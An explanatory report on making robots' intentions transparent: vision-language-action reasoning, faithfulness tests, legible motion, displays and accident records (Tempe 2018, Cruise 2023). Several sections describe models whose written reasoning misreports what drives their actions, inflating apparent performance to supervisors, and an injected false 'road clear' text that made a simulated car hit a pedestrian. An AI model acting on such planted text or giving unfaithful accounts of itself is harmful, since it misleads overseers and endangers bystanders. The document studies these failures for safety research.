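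To test whether the concepts affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues picked groups of units related to "fast" or "slow" and held their activation constant while another model, OpenVLA, performed ten simulated tasks. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with a "fast" group than with a "slow" one. This is good evidence of a causal link, but only for a simple concept that the researchers selected by hand. Speed is a property of the whole movement, whereas a concept like "a child might reach for the handle" may not correspond to any single unit. The team acknowledges that sparse autoencoders are better at separating concepts spread over many units, though they need much more data.

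Later work uses such methods and studies newer models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to find directions for steering the Magma model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applies activation patching to π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. In activation patching, researchers copy internal activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes. With the kettle robot, they could run the model once with the child in view and once without, then copy one layer's activity from the first run into the second. If the robot then slowed down in the empty kitchen, that layer would have carried the information that caused the slowing. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) extends this research to world-action models. All of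 this work requires access to the model's internals, which a family with a home robot is unlikely to have.

### Robots that write out their reasoning

A robot's intentions would be much easier to read if it stated its plan in words. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski and colleagues (2024) trained a robot model to reason step by step in text before each action, and let people correct that text. According to Trinh and colleagues, one human correction per run raised the model's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

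Google DeepMind took a similar approach in Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, which writes out its thinking in ordinary language between movements. Häon and colleagues note that an earlier Gemini Robotics model could also control a robot by writing code, which a programmer, at least, could read. Outsiders cannot tamper with a model's reasoning without its weights, so they have tested models that anyone can download, and none of the tests below includes a Gemini model.

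Much of this testing has used NVIDIA's Alpamayo models for cars. Before each plan, Alpamayo writes one sentence stating a decision and its cause, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps". A separate component then turns random noise into a path, using the images and the sentence. Alpamayo 1.5 followed the first version, Alpamayo-R1, in 2026. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newer version has a stronger language model and was trained on more data, with extra trial-and-error training to make its actions match its text.

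Other developers are abandoning text. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several models from the same year that reason in latent vectors, like those passed between the layers of Figure's robot. This avoids the delay of writing out sentences, but gives observers no text to read.

### How to test faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a robot's written reasoning can improve its performance without faithfully describing why it acts. This can happen even when the robot writes the text before it moves. The model still has the images, so the text and the movement may agree only because both respond to the same thing in them, such as a child.

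Researchers can test whether the robot's plan depends on the text it writes by changing only the text. In an invented example, they collect 100 kitchen scenes in which the kettle robot writes "child on the left, so pass on the right" and then plans a path to the right. They keep the images, the instruction and the random seed fixed, replace the text and compute the plan again.

| Text given to the model | Plans that now pass on the left |
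|---|---|
| Its own text, reinserted | 0 of 100 |
| A paraphrase of its own text | 6 of 100 |
| Nonsense of the same length | 10 of 100 |
| "Child on the right, so pass on the left" | 31 of 100 |

The first row is an equipment check, since reinserting the same text should change nothing. The paraphrase row shows how often a change in wording alone changes the plan. Subtracting that rate from the one in the last row gives 31 − 6 = 25 percentage points, so the meaning of the text decided the direction in roughly a quarter of the scenes. In most of the others, the robot would have passed on the right regardless of the text. With only 100 scenes, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

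Counting changes leaves out their size. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore measure how far the path moves, again subtracting the effect of a paraphrase for each scene:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. If the reversed text moved the kettle robot's path by 14 centimetres and the paraphrase moved it by 4, Δ would be 10 centimetres. For comparison, the team also blanks out the cameras. If that moved the path by 50 centimetres, the meaning of the text would have a fifth of the effect of the images.

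Foutter and colleagues define a much stricter standard, under which the images may influence the action only through the text. A robot that met it would turn right whenever someone replaced its written decision with "turn right". The text would then be a complete account of the decision, but the standard seems poorly suited to tasks such as carrying a kettle, because no sentence gives the exact position of the handle. For most robots, it is more useful to ask which parts of the movement depend on the text, and how strongly.

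### What the tests found

ORION is a driving model that generates a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a decision before it plans a path. Nguyen and colleagues compared its decisions with its plans in a driving simulator and found them consistent in at least 74% of cases at every distance and in every type of scene, and often in more than 90%. The text affected the planned movement, but evidently not through its meaning. On an empty road, replacing ORION's text with a passage it had generated before braking on another occasion shortened its planned travel over three seconds by 44 centimetres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 43 centimetres, and the word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 85 centimetres.

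Manalu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AutoVLA. On one set of recorded drives, the model's path ended on the side named in its text in 187 of 202 cases. Yet deleting the text moved the path by 45 centimetres more than paraphrasing it did, while freely rewriting the stated decision moved it by 20 and negating the decision by less than 2. Someone who only compared the text with the movement would have judged both models to be faithful.

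Alpamayo 1.5 responds to what its text means, at least when the text concerns braking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two inserted sentences on the same empty road. One about a pedestrian reduced the planned travel over two seconds by 35 centimetres, and one about accelerating increased it by 8 centimetres. When they kept inserting a sentence about a nonexistent car, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would normally have been after six seconds. The team warns that these effects are probably upper bounds, because Alpamayo learned from real footage rather than this simulator's images, and a model that has trouble with the images may rely more on the text.

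On recordings of real drives, Manalu and colleagues found a more modest effect. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 64 centimetres more than paraphrasing did. That difference was 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. Deleting the sentence had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. So the model doesn't seem to need its sentence to drive, but a wrong sentence can still steer it off course.

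The same team found that the sentence is nearly useless for predicting direction. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than a coin toss. The measure may explain some of the mismatches, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the plan, and a bend in the road could hide a small nudge. But AutoVLA's path matched its text in 66 of 74 cases on the same set of drives, so the measure can detect agreement where it exists.

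The results for robot arms look contradictory at first, although they come from the same model, DeepThinkVLA. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tabletop tasks set in one scene, so the robot could learn what to do only from language. They replaced each object's name with another, for example "stove" with "cream cheese box", in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 trials of each combination.

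| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning led the robot to succeed in nearly half of all trials despite a wrong instruction, which could not have happened if the text only repeated what the images already determined. The effect was weaker than the team had predicted. They expected success to be 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below. In another model, GraspVLA, the reasoning appears to override the instruction completely. Trinh and colleagues cite a test that paired GraspVLA's reasoning with mismatched instructions, in which the robot did what the reasoning described in 94.2% of trials and never followed the instruction.

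Karnik and colleagues replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text in a wider range of tasks and found almost no effect on the robot's success. The robot succeeded in 86 of 100 trials with its own text, 89 with text corrected to match the scene, 90 with gibberish, 91 with no text, and 91 with the stated action inverted, so that "grasp" became "release". None of these differences is statistically significant.

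The two studies' results are compatible if the text matters mainly when it determines which object the task involves. When Trinh and colleagues swapped object names in the reasoning for other sets of tasks, where the scene or the task format narrows down the goal, success fell by only 3 to 6 points. A kitchen is closer to the tasks where the text determines the object, since the same counter allows many tasks. So if the kettle robot ran on a model like this, "pick up the kettle" might indicate its next goal, but "move slowly past the child" might have no connection to its speed.

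Researchers can also edit the images and have the model write new text. In more than 400 cases across three driving models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that the model had named as the reason for its action. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which is evidence that these models do not simply invent what they describe. But the new path did not always match the new text.

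Another approach is to ask the model what it would do if the scene were different. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models on 7,285 questions of this general kind, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at planning the right path for the changed situation. A good answer to "would you stop if the child moved?" is therefore weak evidence that the robot would stop.

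One possible reason for the disconnect is that a model can often plan well without any reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) argues that driving models learn to rely on shortcuts in their text input, and that their written reasoning is a plausible-sounding by-product. In one test, GPT-4o received false information in that input. It correctly wrote that the car was in a lane going straight, but planned a path that followed the false information.

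### Is imperfect reasoning still worth reading?

A robot's text output can reveal a mistake even when it has no influence on the robot's movement. Karnik and colleagues describe a robot that reported holding a moka pot when its gripper was empty. Some part of the robot had misjudged the scene, and an observer would want to know that before the robot continued.

Software can look for such mistakes much faster than people can. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model that receives the same images as the robot and, after each word of the robot's reasoning, estimates whether the finished reasoning will be correct. They tested it on 730 examples from Alpamayo 1.5, about 176 of which were wrong according to another AI model, Claude Opus 5. It flagged around 152 of those (86%) and raised some 57 false alarms, so nearly three in four of its warnings were justified. When a different model judged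 a smaller sample, the share of errors caught fell to 71%.

The monitor can also intervene by making the robot more likely to choose words that lead to correct reasoning, which raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with a collision fell from 46 to 32. The researchers had selected these drives because the uncorrected model strayed far from the recorded route, so some might have improved on a second attempt anyway. But a rival method, which sampled four complete sentences and kept the best, still had collisions in 46 of the same drives. Over all 888 drives, the monitor's effect on collisions was small and not statistically significant.

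The same technique gave a very different result in DeepThinkVLA. Corrections raised the accuracy of the robot's claims about what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%. This shows the risk of relying on the text, because a supervisor who judged the robot by it would have thought the robot was performing much better.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper did what the text announced. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly during the next ten movements in 9.0% of cases and moved the opposite way in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, it hardly moved. Some of those cases are probably not errors, since a robot has to reach a box before it can grasp it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After the model announced a release, the gripper closed nearly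 three times as often as it opened.

Text can also be true but leave out what matters. "Passing the child on the right" doesn't include the distance or how full the kettle is. Feng and colleagues point out more generally that checking text does not establish whether a movement respects the limits of the robot and its surroundings. There is also often too much text for a person to read. DeepThinkVLA writes a new text every ten movements, and the example that Trinh and colleagues print is about 50 words long, which would take a person around 12 seconds to read. In practice, another program has to read the text, and research on language models suggests that such monitors can fail on exactly the inputs where nothing else would catch the problem.

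Developers could try to make the text more faithful. *Do What You Say* (2025) has the robot generate several candidate batches of actions and keep one whose outcome matches the written plan. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, called Pinocchio, that scores whether the description, justification, decision and movement agree, and they rewarded a driving model for high scores. The trained model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading competing model to rare events that the team had edited into the images. But the team also proves that such agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could learn to produce consistent text while computing its movement some other way. In the team's earlier check of 200 Alpamayo examples, further training often improved the planned path while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

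Greater faithfulness also creates a risk, because false text can then change what the robot does. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo 1.5 and repeatedly inserted text saying the road was clear. Without the false text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the pedestrian stood near the kerb, and in three out of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car that filled the lane, apparently because the obstacle was too conspicuous for the text to override. The trials were few and used a simulator that the model was not trained on, but they suggest that text that controls a robot is most dangerous when it concerns something small and easy to miss, such as a toddler behind a kitchen chair.

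Nguyen and colleagues conclude that neither ORION's loose connection between text and action nor Alpamayo's tight one is satisfactory. They suggest detecting false statements before they reach the part of the model that plans the path, or limiting the text's influence on decisions that affect safety. For the kettle robot, that might mean letting the text determine the destination but not cancel a stop triggered by a separate distance sensor. People could then rely on the text to tell where the robot was going, but they could not reliably tell from it whether the robot would stop.

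There is little evidence from real kitchens for any of this. All the faithfulness tests above used simulations or recorded drives. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, sort the evidence for robot safety into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. They find it particularly thin for methods that act while the model is generating its movements, which is also when written reasoning would have to take effect.

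## Does showing its intentions make a robot safer to be near?

A small child can't read the kettle robot's written reasoning, and an adult who is busy cooking probably won't. Both can see the robot move, so designers can try to show its intentions through its movement.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable movement from legible movement, which are easy to confuse. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, which is predictable but hard for anyone else to read.

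The two properties coincide when only one goal is plausible, but they differ when two cups stand close together, because a hand reaching directly for one cup could be heading for either during much of the movement.

### Reaching for one of two cups

To measure legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who expects the robot to be efficient. At each moment the observer assigns a probability to every possible goal G, given the path ξ from the start S to the hand's current position Q:

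P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest possible cost of getting from a given point to G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave G beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable if the path so far is a detour on the way to it.

Suppose the two cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right, and the robot is reaching for the right one. The experiments used a cost based on squared speed, but distance makes the arithmetic easier, with each 5 centimetres counting as one unit of cost. If the observer initially considers both cups equally likely, most of the formula cancels out:

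P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right) / 5))

Here d_left and d_right are the hand's distances from the two cups. Halfway along a straight path, the hand is 25 centimetres from the left cup and 20.6 from the right, which gives a probability of 0.71. Now suppose the hand moves forward at the same rate but swings outward, so that it is 8 centimetres to the right after a quarter of the time and 13 centimetres to the right after half and three quarters of the time.

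| Share of time elapsed | P(right), straight path | P(right), curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3/4 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives the five moments in the table weights in the ratio 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The straight path scores about 0.60 and the curved one about 0.69, but the curved path is roughly 3 centimetres longer.

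A planner can find such a curve by starting with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the score. With two goals, this process never converges, and the path can become arbitrarily strange, so Dragan and Srinivasa use a bound, β, to limit how inefficient the path can be. Curving doesn't help if the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row, because any curve would suggest one of the others.

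More worryingly for safety, legible paths can pass closer to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner moves the path much nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side best distinguishes the two goals. If a child stood on that side of the kettle robot, the arm would swing hot water towards her to make its goal clear. The planner would have to put a minimum distance from people ahead of the legibility score.

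### What observers inferred

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch slowed-down videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored higher the earlier they answered correctly. They averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, since path type explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

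Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected HERB to do, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to push against that object for support. This disagreement is a problem for the whole method, because the planner needs a model of what the observer considers efficient. A toddler's expectations of a robot arm may also differ from those of the participants.

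In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, exaggerating the dot's path improved people's scores up to a point and then stopped helping. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot, which fetched a coloured cup while the participant gathered the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, participants worked out which one the robot was reaching for in 33% less time if its movement was legible rather than predictable. The whole task did not become significantly faster, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to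 check their guess.

In shared control, where a person and a robot steer together, the robot's guess about what the person wants also matters. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports a test in a two-dimensional simulation, with 100 trials for each version of the robot. Participants correctly identified the robot's guess in 54 trials with standard movement, 96 with moderately legible movement and 99 with highly legible movement. But the paper concludes that making intentions as explicit as possible does not necessarily improve the collaboration.

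Learned policies complicate this, because they may have no explicit cost function for a planner to adjust. Researchers have begun to build legibility into diffusion models, which generate movement by refining random noise. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same time-weighted score. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and relying on someone to set the strength of the effect by hand. Even if these methods succeed, legible movement shows only where the kettle is going, so a robot that had failed to detect the child could make its goal clear while moving straight towards her.

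### Which intention should a moving robot show?

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway needs to know on which side it will pass, but usually not where it is going. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared five versions of a wheeled robot that differed only in what their movement was meant to reveal. Each of the 45 participants met all five versions in a hallway 2 metres wide. They walked from end to end putting stickers on easels while the robot repeatedly came towards them.

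The researchers calculated at each moment how close the robot and the person would get if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted distance rose above 80 centimetres and stayed there.

| What the robot's movement signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach |
|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 1.63 seconds |
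| Passing side, chosen at random and then fixed | 1.22 seconds |
| Passing side, chosen to avoid the person's likely side | 1.16 seconds |
| Nothing | 0.28 seconds |
| Destination | 0.08 seconds |

At the participants' average walking speed and the robot's top speed, the gap between them closed at about 1.4 metres a second. With the best strategy, they therefore resolved the conflict around 2.3 metres before passing each other, compared with about 40 centimetres without a signal. Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing, which makes sense in a hallway, where a robot coming towards you can only be heading for the end behind you.

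Goyal and colleagues take an earlier resolution as evidence that people understood the robot earlier. They may be right, but a conflict can also resolve earlier because the robot gets out of the way. The version that resolved conflicts earliest also did the most avoiding, 23% of the total compared with 9% for the version that signalled its destination. Participants' ratings of how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between versions. The explanation may not matter much for safety, since the person has more room either way, but it does matter for deciding whether to credit transparency with the result.

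People tended to pass on the same side, but this local custom does not explain the advantage of signalling a side. The robot that signalled a randomly chosen side broke the custom more often than any other version, yet it still resolved conflicts earlier than the robots that signalled no side.

The team repeated the test using three of the five versions and 45 different people, who were listening to an audio passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robots that signalled a side again resolved conflicts earlier, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot without a signal. This is encouraging because people in a kitchen rarely watch the robot. But the participants' average age was under 24 in both studies, and the robot never moved faster than 0.33 metres a second.

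### Lights, sounds and projected paths

A robot's movement can show which cup it will reach for or which side it will pass on, but it can't show a bystander that the kettle is full. Designers can add other signals, such as the lights and sounds that the invented cleaning robot used to reach IEEE 7001's first level for bystanders. A light can show a few states, such as "moving" or "waiting", to anyone who has learned the colours. A sound also reaches people facing away, although a beep alone doesn't show where the robot is going.

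A projector can draw the robot's path on the floor, where everyone in the room can see it. If the robot moves at half a metre a second, a line showing its next three seconds of travel would be 1.5 metres long. Augmented reality can also show the arm's path in the air, but only to someone wearing a headset or looking through a phone, and the child will be doing neither. An external display on an automated car can use lights, symbols or text to show pedestrians whether the car will give way. However, several people may read a message meant for one of them, and the message gives no information about the car in the next lane.

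If Goyal and colleagues' results carry over from movement to pictures, a projector should emphasise which side the robot will pass on rather than its destination. But a display can't show more of the plan than the robot has computed, and a model that outputs half a second of movement at a time would give it only 25 centimetres to show. If the robot had failed to detect the child, the projector would still draw a steady, reassuring line past her.

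### Watching a robot decide

A display can also show how the robot selects its actions. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) argue that a user should be able to ask for an accurate, understandable account of a robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability. Their tool, ABOD3, is a plan editor for developing and debugging robots. They recommend drawing the robot's plan as a diagram whose parts blink as the robot uses them. Sound would not work well for this, since some robots consult parts of their plan thousands of times a minute.

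The same three researchers ran experiments in which people watched a robot with or without a live display of its decision process. People who saw the display described what the robot was doing more accurately and were more certain that it was "thinking". They could be right if "thinking" just means choosing between actions. But someone who takes it to mean human-like thought might also expect the robot to have common sense, such as knowing that hot water is dangerous to a child. The participants only watched the robot, so the experiments are evidence about understanding rather than about safety near a robot.

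Information that helps a robot's developer may not help a parent whose child uses it. Theodorou and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Tullio and others, which found that people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered raw sensor information, although they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. For such users, a simple progress bar might be more useful than a diagram of the robot's plan. Theodorou and colleagues also acknowledge that transparency could make some robots less useful. A companion robot for children, for example, may depend on a level of trust that transparency would reduce.

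### Feeling safe and being safe

People's sense of safety is easier to measure than their actual safety. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that legible movement can improve perceived safety, comfort and trust. These affect whether people accept a robot at home, but they can change independently of the risk of injury.

The tea and hallway experiments both show this mismatch. The tea makers understood the robot sooner when it moved legibly, but rated their safety and comfort the same as when it moved predictably. The distracted walkers resolved conflicts earlier with a robot that signalled which side it would take, but their ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly.

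The tea experiment also included a robot whose arm twisted and turned on its way to the cup, following paths the researchers had chosen to conceal its goal. Participants gave this robot lower ratings, and some leaned back from the arm. But they still gathered ingredients while it was moving, and they complained mostly about coordination rather than danger. Dragan and colleagues suspected that the laboratory setting had led participants to trust the robot too much. If so, asking people whether they feel safe is a poor way to test whether they are keeping a safe distance.

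Counting injuries would be a better measure of safety than predicted distance, but experiments are far too small for it. The 45 attentive participants in the hallway study met the robot about 1,350 times in total. If a robot injured someone once in 10,000 encounters, a study of that size would have an 87% chance of recording no injuries. Predicted distance is a reasonable substitute because a robot can't hit someone without getting close, but it misses dangers such as a splash from a kettle that the robot carries past without coming close.

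### When a display causes overtrust

A display can make an accident more likely if it leads people to pay less attention. Suppose the kettle robot fails to detect the child on one trip in 100, and a parent who is watching notices nine out of ten of these failures. That leaves one dangerous trip in 1,000. If a screen reading "route clear" makes the parent relax and notice only half of the failures, there will be five dangerous trips in 1,000, even though the robot detects the child as often as before and the screen is correct on 99% of trips.

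Spoken explanations carry the same risk. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that robots should aim for justified trust, meaning confidence that matches what the robot can do. They warn that explanations generated by language models can be convincing even when they are wrong or unfaithful. "I can see the child and will keep my distance" would reassure most parents, who could not check it. Their position paper does not measure how often people are misled.

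Displays can also reduce overtrust if they show the robot's weaknesses. Theodorou and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others, in which feedback about an automated system's failures helped people learn when to rely on it. The kettle robot's screen might therefore do more good by showing "camera blocked on the left" than "route clear", though it can only show weaknesses that the robot can detect.

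### Should displays appear only at critical moments?

Mazzola and colleagues warn that too much transparency can overwhelm people. A screen that is always on also competes with the child for a parent's attention. One option is to show information only when it matters. Theodorou and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) in which a robot explained its behaviour only when it classified that behaviour as abnormal.

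Theodorou and colleagues object that this may replace one black box with another, since nobody can guarantee that a robot will recognise its own misbehaviour. They also note that recognising a problem is often easier than diagnosing it. A robot may detect that its sensor readings don't match its predictions without knowing why, and its warning could still be useful. But a kettle robot that has failed to detect the child may give no warning, just as it would not set off an event-triggered recorder.

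Designers could instead define critical moments in advance and detect them separately. For instance, the robot could sound a warning whenever it carries water above 50 degrees and a simple proximity sensor, independent of the learned model, registers something within two metres. This would cover the child the model missed, if the sensor picked her up. But the warning would also go off for every chair and every passing adult. In a small kitchen that might happen dozens of times a day, and the family would probably stop responding to it. Legible movement has an advantage here, because the robot can steer clearly to one side on every trip without interrupting anyone.

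## How do records help people supervise robots and investigate accidents?

People use a robot's records to stop it before it does harm, to find out why something went wrong, and to spot patterns across many robots. Each use requires something different from the recorder. A parent trying to stop the kettle robot needs one clear fact within a second. An investigator can spend months on a log but needs it to be complete. An engineer comparing a thousand robots needs the same few entries from each, including from trips where nothing went wrong.

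### Can a supervisor react in time?

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1.5 metres a second, and a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem on a screen, decide what to do and press the stop button. In that time the arm travels:

1.5 m/s × 1.5 s = 2.25 m

Many robot arms can't reach that far, so the movement would usually be over before the supervisor pressed the button. An arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs another 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.225 metres to stop.

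Slower movement makes live oversight more realistic, but tasks take longer. To cover no more than 20 centimetres during the supervisor's reaction, the robot would have to move at about 13 centimetres a second, and it would take 30 seconds to cross a four-metre kitchen. Advance notice also works if a display shows each movement at least 1.5 seconds before it begins. A modular planner that has computed the whole path to the table can give this much notice until it replans, but a vision-language-action model can't if it outputs only half a second of movement at a time.

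The remaining option is an automatic check. Software that reacts within 50 milliseconds would let the arm travel only 7.5 centimetres before it began to brake. But the software has to recognise the danger. Some methods intervene when a robot is uncertain, but Kim and colleagues describe them as immature. Such a method would do nothing if the robot were confident that the route was clear, whereas a separate proximity sensor doesn't depend on the robot's confidence.

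All of this assumes the supervisor is watching. Automated cars have the longest public accident record of any robots that act among people, and some of those accidents happened while the supervisor was looking away.

### The fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Uber's procedures required the operator behind the wheel to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

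Uber's software logged each object it detected, the object's label and predicted path, and the car's planned actions. Cameras filmed the road and the operator, and Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber held most of this evidence. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave the investigators a summary of the events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor data, which they used to build a timeline. The investigators also compared Uber's data on the car's motion with Volvo's and found them consistent. They could not check the labels this way, because Volvo's modules did not record what Uber's software perceived.

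| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
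| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its movement. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. So although the sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, the software never used her steady progress across the road to predict that she would keep walking. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

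When the software finally detected that a collision was imminent, it did not brake, because Uber had built in a one-second delay called action suppression. Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no alert. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

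The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react. An alert at the start of the delay would also have come too late. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A slightly earlier, correct prediction of the woman's path would probably have made far more difference than removing the delay, although the delay is the most striking detail in the log. Uber's software could increase braking only gradually, by 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if it had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. When the software predicted, 2.5 seconds before the impact, that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, the car was still about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within its normal limits.

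The camera facing the operator showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her phone was out of the camera's view, so investigators needed her phone records to establish that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

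Because of a communication delay in the system, the data did not show whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took over. The published timeline shows when each label changed, but not what in the sensor data led the system to label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video. The woman becomes visible in the video only about 2 seconds before the impact, which could mislead viewers into thinking that no driver could have seen her in time.

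The companies also used the stored data to test what might have prevented the crash. Volvo's own emergency braking system was off, because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are encouraging for independent automatic checks, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

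Uber ran the sensor data recorded in the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the new version would have correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the actual impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber wrote that version after the crash and ran the test itself, so the result is weak evidence that the software would respond correctly to a different pedestrian on a different road.

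### Cruise and the San Francisco crash, 2023

Investigators in Tempe got the data they asked for. Five years later in San Francisco, Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had clear recordings of an accident but failed to tell regulators what they showed. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and seriously injuring her.

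The car's data showed why it moved a second time. According to Cruise's summary of findings by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, the car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other driver's car before the collision. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. A video of the crash would show the dragging but neither error. The software's record of a side impact, read without the video, would make pulling over look reasonable.

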